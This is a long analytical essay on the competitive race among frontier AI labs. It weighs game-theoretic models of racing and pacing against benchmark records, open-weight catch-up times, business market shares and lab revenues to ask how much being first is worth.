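If being first is worth less than people think, talk of a race may itself be driving the labs. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race, and listed cutting corners on safety among the possible harms. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that militaries were in an AI arms race, but warned that competitors who believed in one might test their systems less. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Each country takes the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent and spends more in response, which then looks like proof that the race already existed.

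The inequality from Askell and colleagues shows when this could happen between labs. Suppose a lab gets 10 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 8 if only it cuts corners, and 4 if both do. Being careful is then the better choice whenever the lab thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Two labs that each put the chance at 80 percent will both test thoroughly. If talk of a race lowers their estimates to 60 percent, both will cut corners even though the rewards haven't changed, and each will see its suspicion confirmed.

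If the 8 were 12, however, a lab would do better by cutting corners whatever its rival did, and talk would make no difference. So the self-fulfilling argument holds only if labs would be cautious when they trusted their rivals to be cautious too.

There is good evidence that companies use talk of a race to seek government money and oppose regulation. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, although his main stated objection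 was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

It is harder to show that talk of a race changes how labs test. Arbel and Tokson offer no measurements, and they say the race may put real pressure on labs or may just be a "convenient alibi" for those that neglect safety. A lab that only wanted an alibi would have tested too little anyway, and would find another excuse if this one stopped working.

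### Lasting leads and profitable short ones

Arbel and Tokson name two technological leads that have lasted for decades, one in stealth aircraft and the other in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips. These leads depend on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that people learn on the job and can't easily write down. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI is different because it spreads through papers, products and staff who change employers.

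AI leads may come to look more like the lead in lithography. Frontier models now require enormous data centers, and Arbel and Tokson themselves expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits on AI progress. But the lasting advantage could belong to the labs' suppliers. Goldstein and Salib, whose argument covers only the market for models, consider the markets for making chips and lithography machines substantially more concentrated. A lab that buys its chips from the same supplier as its rivals has no lead in chips, though Google, which designs its own, might.

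Labs can also make their advances harder to copy. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes open models catching up with the frontier within months, but expects the future to depend on a contest between firms that protect their models' best abilities and others that try to copy them cheaply. An obvious defence is to keep a model inside the company. Outsiders then can't distil it by querying it or learn from seeing the product, although employees can still leave and hackers can still break in.

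Fast copying is also weak evidence about whether leading is profitable, since the leader can make money before the copies arrive. Goldstein and Salib accept this. They compare the AI market to the patent system, which rewards inventors with a temporary monopoly, and suggest that frontier labs may earn unusually high profits until followers compete them away. The labs then have to innovate again to earn such profits again. This is an argument against permanent dominance, but companies in such a market would still have a recurring financial incentive to be first.

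How much profit a lab loses by testing for safety depends on how its rivals catch up. Suppose a new ability brings extra profit for four months, until others offer it too. If rivals can begin work only after seeing the product, a lab that tests for six more weeks still gets the full four months, just later. If a rival is developing the same ability independently and will release it on a fixed date, six more weeks of testing uses up about a third of the four months. Rivals who copy a product are therefore a weaker reason to hurry than rivals who are equally advanced, and the leading American labs are close to equal.

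Arbel and Tokson concede that the advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They doubt that self-improving AI would keep a leader ahead, because research usually brings diminishing returns, but their main objection is that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. They call pursuing superintelligence "a race toward a brick wall". Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Both warn that the prize could destroy whoever wins it, which is different from claiming that the prize is small or soon shared. An executive who believes that his own lab could control a superintelligence, and that his rivals probably couldn't, will see that danger as a reason to get there first.

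## The view that labs race because their rivals do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two frontier labs said they would like AI to develop more slowly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought artificial general intelligence was five to ten years away, said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei, who thought it might take only one or two years, replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator suggested that everyone should hope for a delay, Hassabis answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," according to transcripts from the World Economic Forum and the newsletter A Letter a Day. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes that answer to Amodei. Transformer also reports that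 Hassabis, in a separate panel, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in.

These remarks suggest a third view, that labs hurry mainly because their rivals do. An executive may judge correctly that being first has only modest value and still refuse to slow down alone. Better information about the market would then change little, because the executive would need to know that rivals were slowing down too.

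Amodei blamed foreign governments more than other companies. He said the labs couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". In September, six AI and chip companies, including Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI.

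Labs' actions are better evidence than their executives' public statements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said afterwards that labs might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. So a lab can stop on its own, at least briefly, when it sees an immediate danger.

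### Whether an agreement to slow down would hold

Transformer and Axios both called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In that case, an agreement to slow down would collapse unless somebody enforced it. If each lab would instead be careful as long as its rival was, trust might be enough to sustain the agreement.

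Hassabis's answer fits either situation, because in both he would rather every lab paused than every lab raced. Nobody asked him what he would do if everyone else paused and he could secretly carry on, which would help distinguish the two.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as a central part of the case for racing, and rejects it. The paper argues that racing may bring less benefit than people think and makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, also disputes the label, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Those estimates can change whether a lab does better by racing. For example, a lab might gain $50 billion by racing past a careful rival but lose $1 trillion in a disaster. If racing raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss is $10 billion, so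 the lab does better to race. If it raises the chance by ten points, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the lab does better to stay careful. Two labs can therefore disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma because they disagree about the danger.

### Why firms might race at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Splitting one large lab into several smaller ones would therefore make the race more dangerous.

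They also find that firms gain on average from achieving artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose by achieving it but race anyway. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

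It can be rational for a firm to race because its rivals do. Suppose the technology is worth $100 billion to whoever builds it safely, a disaster costs every firm $400 billion, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A firm without rivals would expect to gain $70 billion and lose $120 billion, so it wouldn't build. If a rival is building anyway, a firm that stays out still expects to lose $120 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to gain $35 billion and lose $120 billion. The firm expects a net loss either way, but the loss is $35 billion smaller if it joins.

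The size of the disaster makes no difference to that comparison, which would still favour joining by $35 billion if the disaster cost $4 trillion. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) builds a theory on the fact that the disaster's cost cancels out. The "suicide region" is his term for the conditions under which firms rationally deploy a system at an expected loss, and he finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not work as warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

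But the cancellation fails if joining adds to the danger. If a second competitor made both firms hurry and raised the chance of disaster from 30 to 40 percent, the firm would expect to lose $130 billion on balance by joining and $120 billion by staying out, so it would stay out. Tan's result is therefore most convincing for a lab that thinks the others will cause the same disaster with or without it.

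It also depends on a large prize. Tan assumes the second firm gets roughly nothing, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume firms see enormous value in being first. If the prize in the example were $10 billion, joining would be better by only $3.5 billion, and one extra percentage point of risk would outweigh that. An executive who overrates the prize may therefore enter a race he would otherwise avoid, even if rivals prompted him to consider it.

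*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure how much of the extra risk from racing comes from competition for the prize. The rest comes from shared hazard, because a disaster would harm every lab but each lab ignores the risk to the others. In the paper's simulations, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk if development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. The scenario is invented, but the results count against the idea that the prize hardly matters.

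The two models also differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down in response, which may leave all of them better off. In the simulations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down only part of the way, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. This gives labs a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita points out, because a common rule spares a firm from choosing between safety and keeping up.

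### When a firm would stop

In Tan's model, a rival keeps going whatever a firm does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the rival respond. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Further development can set off a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this danger lasts until both stop.

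When the two firms are level, each is willing to stop once

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial t_i} \le \lambda$$

Here π is the firm's profit, *tᵢ* is how far it has taken the technology, and λ is the hazard rate, the rate at which disaster strikes while development continues. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from going a little further. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3 percent. The firm continues if that month has a 2 percent chance of destroying those profits, and stops if the chance is 4 percent.

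Because only the proportional gain matters, some mistakes about the prize have no effect. An executive who overrates all his company's future profits tenfold also overrates tenfold what a disaster would destroy, so he stops at the same point. It is different if he overrates how much being ahead adds to profit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms go on until the hazard rate reaches

$$\beta + \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

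where β measures how fast a firm's market grows with its own technology, and γ how strongly its share of the market depends on being ahead. In one illustration β is 0.3 and γ is 1. Competition for share then raises the hazard that firms will accept from 0.3 to 0.8. If the true γ were close to zero, learning this would make them stop much earlier.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice. The rival no longer has to worry about falling behind, so it prefers to stop too. Competing firms therefore develop the technology further than a single firm would, but stop before disaster.

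This reassuring result assumes that stopping is safe. If the systems firms have already built stay dangerous, a firm faces that danger whether or not it stops, so it compares its gain from continuing with how fast the danger is growing. No firm then stops because of a risk that is severe but steady. A higher level of risk even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

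### Slow news and distrust

Real labs can't immediately see when a rival has stopped. If one lab stops, its rival keeps developing until it finds out, so the lab that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that if labs learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. If they learn of it faster, both eventually stop, but somewhat late, because each would rather stop second.

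In their numerical example, firms must take more than 15 periods on average to learn that a rival has halted before racing forever can sustain itself. If a period is a year, which would fit the example's 10 percent discount rate, that is far longer than any lab could hide a halt. But the example assumes extreme danger, with a disaster expected after about one period of further racing. If the danger were smaller, firms would need to learn of a halt sooner in order to cooperate.

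Distrust does more damage in Fudenberg and Koh's next case, where each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. If trust is low enough, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, two rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, they are unlikely to race forever.

In the same example, with an average delay of two periods, trust is too low if a firm gives its rival less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, and high if it gives more than about 17 percent. Doubling the odds from there cuts the chance that two rational firms race forever to a quarter at most. Firms in this much danger need very little trust. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how great the danger is. A real rival may be rational and keep going because it believes the danger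 is small, and a lab that doesn't share that belief will find it just as hard to stop.

Modest improvements in monitoring can make cooperation harder. Two firms with moderate trust might agree to stop on the same day. But if each could soon check whether the other had stopped, each would be tempted to carry on until it had checked, and then neither would stop. In the example, with an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, the firms no longer stop together once the average delay before they can check falls below about 2.3 periods. Stopping first and waiting for the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. A little more openness between labs might therefore achieve nothing or do harm, even if a lot more would work.

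### When racing and pacing are both stable

Most advocates of pacing don't ask labs to stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

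Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β now the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. *H* is a hazard rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. Racing and pacing are both equilibria when

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \le H \le (1-g)\,\alpha$$

If *H* is below this range, the danger is too small to keep firms pacing. If it is above the range, always racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

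Inside the range, the third view fits best. Both firms know exactly what being ahead is worth, and both would be better off pacing (except at the very bottom of the range), but they may still race because each expects the other to. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and *H* is 0.9. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival won't pace, ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. A more accurate estimate of the rival's intentions could change the outcome immediately, while a more accurate estimate of the prize would help only if it lowered α or β enough to move the firms out of the range.

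The range has width (1 − *g*)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress harms a firm more and narrower when safety research is faster. But the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, so better safety research alone may not be enough to make two suspicious labs slow down.

Labs also keep new models private for a time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of danger, this delay can undermine pacing. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can notice, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races. Pacing survives only if the gap between building a model and deploying it is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside the labs, which Amodei has proposed for the whole industry, could let rivals see a speed-up before a release.

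### The belief that the safer lab should lead

In all these models, firms care about profit and survival. Some people in AI also care about which lab wins. In 2016, for example, Musk was distressed at the thought of DeepMind winning. This motive can be strong even in someone who expects no commercial reward.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman included a version of this view in their 2016 model of an AI race, under the name "enmity". *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also discusses the term. In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

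A lab may have nothing against its rivals and still think them careless. To its leaders, the value of finishing first is then

$$V + (h_r - h_o)\,L$$

where *V* is the commercial prize, *hᵣ* is the chance of disaster they expect if a rival wins, *hₒ* is the chance they expect if they win, and *L* is how much they think a disaster would cost. Suppose they put the rival's risk at 10 percent, their own at 5 percent and the cost at $1 trillion. Trust in themselves then adds $50 billion to the prize. If they had believed that *V* was $100 billion and learned that it was only $10 billion, the total would fall from $150 billion to $60 billion. They would have corrected a tenfold error about the market and kept 40 percent of their reason to win. If they count the harm to humanity and not just to their company, *L* is far larger and the commercial prize hardly matters.

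The obvious weakness of this reasoning is that every lab can follow it. If two labs each believe the other is twice as dangerous, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong. Hurrying can also eliminate the advantage that justified it. If the lab in the example rushes enough to raise its own risk from 5 to 10 percent, it is no safer than its rival, and the extra $50 billion is gone.

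Worry about rivals has also added a competitor, since alarm at OpenAI's speed led Anthropic's founders to start their own lab. The reasoning of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that one more firm pushes all the others to move faster. Anthropic would have to make its rivals much safer to offset that.

Amodei believes that a lab can encourage its rivals to adopt responsible practices, through what he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November 2026 essay he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example comes from hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

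This strategy could work well for practices that job candidates can see and care about, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to work for speed, because a competitor can easily copy a published safety method but has to give up part of its position to copy a delay. The evidence for the strategy is also Amodei's own recollection, and he has reason to think well of it.

He admits there is "a real tension", because the lead that gives a company more influence over its rivals "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this for six years, has made many mistakes, and has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. He also applies the argument for a safer leader to countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to keep going even if every American lab is willing to slow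 down.

Critics think the tension is worse than Amodei allows. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. An executive could sincerely do both if he thought somebody would build such a system anyway and his own lab would be the most careful. But if several labs reason this way, each gives the others evidence that somebody will build it anyway.

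## How long commercial leads last and what they earn

How much a lab loses by waiting depends on how long it would have stayed ahead and how much more it would have earned in that time. Test scores and company accounts provide rough estimates of both.

### How long a lab keeps the best model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year. Because that pace has been steady, a gap in points corresponds to a length of time.

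Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174, and the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. At the usual pace, that gap is worth

$$\frac{174-169}{14}\times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by November 17, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Anthropic had held its four-month lead for about eight days.

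Labs work on new models for months before anyone outside sees them, so a company that looks four months behind may have a model as good as the leader's almost ready. The conversion doesn't account for this, because it assumes that rivals start from the models they have already released.

Epoch's dated scores also show how long each lab has held the record since September 2024.

| Lab | Period with the highest score | Length |
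|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 to March 31, 2025 | 200 days |
| Google DeepMind | March 31 to April 16, 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | April 16 to November 18, 2025 | 216 days |
| Google DeepMind | November 18 to December 11, 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 to June 9, 2026 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | June 9 to early September 2026 | about 90 days |

OpenAI held the record for about 94 percent of the 21 months before June 2026, which counts against the view that leads fade within months. Individual models lost their place quickly, but usually to another OpenAI model, and each time Google took the record, OpenAI won it back within little more than three weeks.

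But OpenAI's margin was often tiny, and so was Anthropic's when it took the lead. Fable 5 set the record in June with 162.5 points, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's 90 percent range for each model extends about three points either way, so GPT-5.5 Pro may have been the better model. Epoch also revises its scores. Lee gave Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November its score was 169. That three-point revision is more than half the size of Fable 5.2's lead.

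A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields such as chip design, finance and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. A bank that wants code and a mathematician who wants proofs could reasonably disagree about which lab is ahead.

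A leading model can fall far down the rankings in a year. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks that model second of the 148 Epoch was tracking at the model's release in November 2025. It now ranks 61st of 240.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Companies that host open-weight models compete with each other on price, so a lab can charge a premium for an ability only until an open-weight model offers something close to it.

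Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a proprietary model first reaching a given score and the release of a major open-weight model that matched it. He used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days behind in January 2025. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

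An open-weight model falls a day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, started 95 days behind in the summer and would have been more than six months behind by then. For customers who rely on one company's open models, the gap therefore varies between about two and six months.

The measured lead also depends on the index. By Epoch's scores and release dates, the first commercial model to reach Kimi K3's level came out 133 days before it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long advocated open software, but its estimate is longer than Raschka's latest figure. The report also found that either an open or a commercial model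 will do for tasks under eight hours long. A customer with only such tasks has little reason to pay for the leading model.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but that still gives society little time to prepare. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

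All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their true leads could be longer.

A follower can also match the leader's test scores without winning customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm it caused. They think this has changed, because GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By August, Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had probably grown by then, but open models clearly no longer serve only hobbyists.

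### Whether business customers switch

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. OpenAI used to be the clear leader, but Anthropic overtook it in May 2026, with 41 percent to OpenAI's 39, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the data. If OpenAI's lead began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it lasted three and a half years, much longer than any spell in Epoch's table.

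By July Anthropic had almost 44 percent and OpenAI almost 40, but OpenAI then began to grow faster. *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, concluded that companies are not very loyal and move between labs as new models come out.

OpenAI's published share rose by about a point when Anthropic overtook it. If customers had been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in large numbers, OpenAI's share should have fallen. Companies seem more likely to have added Anthropic while they kept paying OpenAI, although new customers could also have offset the ones OpenAI lost.

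Another figure from Ramp suggests that buying from both is common. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month, and 55.9 percent did so in September (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). If the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI are also percentages of all businesses in the sample, they add up to about 84, so at least 28 percent of businesses must have paid both labs, which is half of those that paid for AI.

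A customer that already pays two labs can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract. It still counts as a customer of both, even if most of its money goes to the better or cheaper model. The customer shares Ramp reports could therefore stay steady even if spending shifted a great deal. Ramp declined to publish the amounts spent.

The amounts spent matter because a few companies do most of the spending. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reported that the top 1 percent of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical company. At those rates, a heavy spender with 1,000 employees pays $7.4 million a month and a typical company of the same size pays about $12,000, yet each counts as one adopter. Ramp's sample of more than 70,000 businesses also leans towards technology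 companies and leaves out many large corporations that use other providers.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed OpenAI's faster growth to developers increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July and which he called really good. He thought Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and because Anthropic had to keep users' data for 30 days. Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch's index at the time, so if Kharazian is right, some customers chose a slightly weaker model because it came on better terms.

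### Leads that have lasted

OpenAI's lead among consumers has lasted far longer than any lead in capability. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by December 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), published by Epoch. Google had taken the capability record twice by then, but ChatGPT remained dominant both times. Anthropic has succeeded with businesses but has not come close to ChatGPT's popularity with consumers. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott calls Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Parameter, a less reliable source, puts ChatGPT's share of the AI platform market at 50 percent, Gemini's at 22 percent and Claude's at 10 percent.

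ChatGPT is the best evidence that arriving first can bring lasting market share. Its name has become almost a synonym for "chatbot", and most people who use one for recipes and homework have no reason to follow benchmarks.

ChatGPT's lead among consumers has earned OpenAI less than the number of users suggests, because most of them pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI spent over $8 billion in 2025 on the computing power to answer users' requests, about half of it for free users. They estimate that advertising could bring in between $2 billion and $15 billion a year even if ChatGPT gained no more users. The top of that range would make the consumer lead very profitable, but the bottom would cover only about half of what free users cost in 2025.

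Large companies also seem slow to switch providers. Sevilla and colleagues expect business contracts to keep customers longer than consumer subscriptions do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted that labs would keep more than half of their revenue after paying to run their models. It found that they did through 2025, though not for the reason it had expected. Margins on the newest models were poor, but the average held up because labs sold more of their cheaper, older models and more corporate deals. Customers who accept an older model have some reason to buy it other than frontier performance, such as reliability or the trouble of switching.

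Azhar found that most of Anthropic's revenue came from models at most six months old, which fits less well with this. Perhaps Anthropic's customers, many of them programmers, care more about having the latest model than the average corporate buyer.

### Prices at the top

A lab with one of the best models can charge more for it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, two and a half times what it was then charging for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still matched its main rival, Fable 5.1, on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40 percent of the cost per task, partly because it used fewer tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

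Anthropic responded in November with Fable 5.2, which costs $8 and $40, a fifth less than Astra's September price and considerably less than Fable 5.1 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Mowshowitz adds that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic already sold. A lab can therefore compete with its own slightly older products as well as with its rivals.

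Competition from open-weight models lowers prices. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading commercial model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 percent as much. Another open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much.

Competition may not be the only reason prices are low. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued that investors' money has been subsidizing customers, as it once did at other technology companies, and that the labs will have to earn more from customers once public shareholders demand profits. If so, some of today's low prices are a way to buy market share, and the labs offering them must expect customers to stay.

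### What the leaders earn

Anthropic's filing for its stock offering and the results that followed are the clearest evidence of what a leading lab earns. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Its growth rates imply about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.8 billion in the first. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

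Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when Anthropic sells through a cloud company such as Amazon, it records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI has counted only its own share. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole revenue gap. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept a quarter of each payment, its revenue under OpenAI's method would be $14.7 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's.

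Anthropic has begun to make money. In the third quarter it had an operating profit of about $1.8 billion, or 11 percent of revenue, before counting the cost of the stock it gives to employees. Sacra, a company that researches private firms, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. The official accounts show a third-quarter loss of $23.3 billion, but nearly $22 billion of that came from revaluing notes and other financial instruments, which used no cash.

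Anthropic's computing bill was $9.9 billion for the quarter. Revenue was 1.72 times that bill, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, and Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. A lab whose sales grow faster than it planned has to rent computers at whatever price it can get, which reduces what it earns from being ahead when demand is highest.

Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, called Anthropic the clear winner in making money from AI models and credited Claude Code. They wrote in July, and the third-quarter results later confirmed the profit their title predicted. Their case is strong, because in nine months Anthropic multiplied its quarterly revenue, became profitable by its own measure and passed OpenAI.

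PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its June valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times its third-quarter rate. The company would also need to keep 40 to 50 percent of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. If that margin fell below 35 percent, Anthropic would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. By these estimates, a lasting price war would hurt shareholders far more than a few months in second place.

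### How long a lead must last to pay for itself

A lead pays for itself when the extra profit it brings covers what the lab spent to get it. In simple form:

$$\text{months of lead needed} = \frac{D}{s \times G}$$

*D* is the cost of development, *G* is monthly gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the models), and *s* is the share of that profit the lab would lose if it were not ahead.

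Sevilla and colleagues give figures for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. Because OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, they counted all the company's sales in those four months. OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion running its models, which left $2 billion of gross profit, or $500 million a month. In the four months before the launch, it had spent about $5 billion on research and development.

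If all the profit depended on having the best model, OpenAI would have needed to lead for ten months to recover the $5 billion. It replaced GPT-5 after four months, and by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it. Salaries, marketing and administration used up the remaining $2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before counting research.

But not all the profit can have depended on leading, because hundreds of millions of people would have kept using ChatGPT if its model had been slightly worse than Google's. If half the profit depended on leading, the break-even point rises to 20 months, and if a quarter did, it rises to 40. Nobody has measured this share, *s*, but OpenAI's GPT-4 took Epoch's record in March 2023 and held it for less than a year, and since September 2024 no lab has held it for eight months in a row.

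That calculation makes chasing the lead look like a worse investment than it is, for two reasons. Sevilla and colleagues point out that research for one model also helps to build the next, which may earn far more. And a lab that settled for second place would still have to spend heavily to stay there, so the relevant cost is how much more a lab spends to lead than to follow closely. Suppose a close follower would have spent $4 billion where OpenAI spent $5 billion. The lead then cost only $1 billion, and if half the profit depended on the lead, OpenAI would have earned that back in four months.

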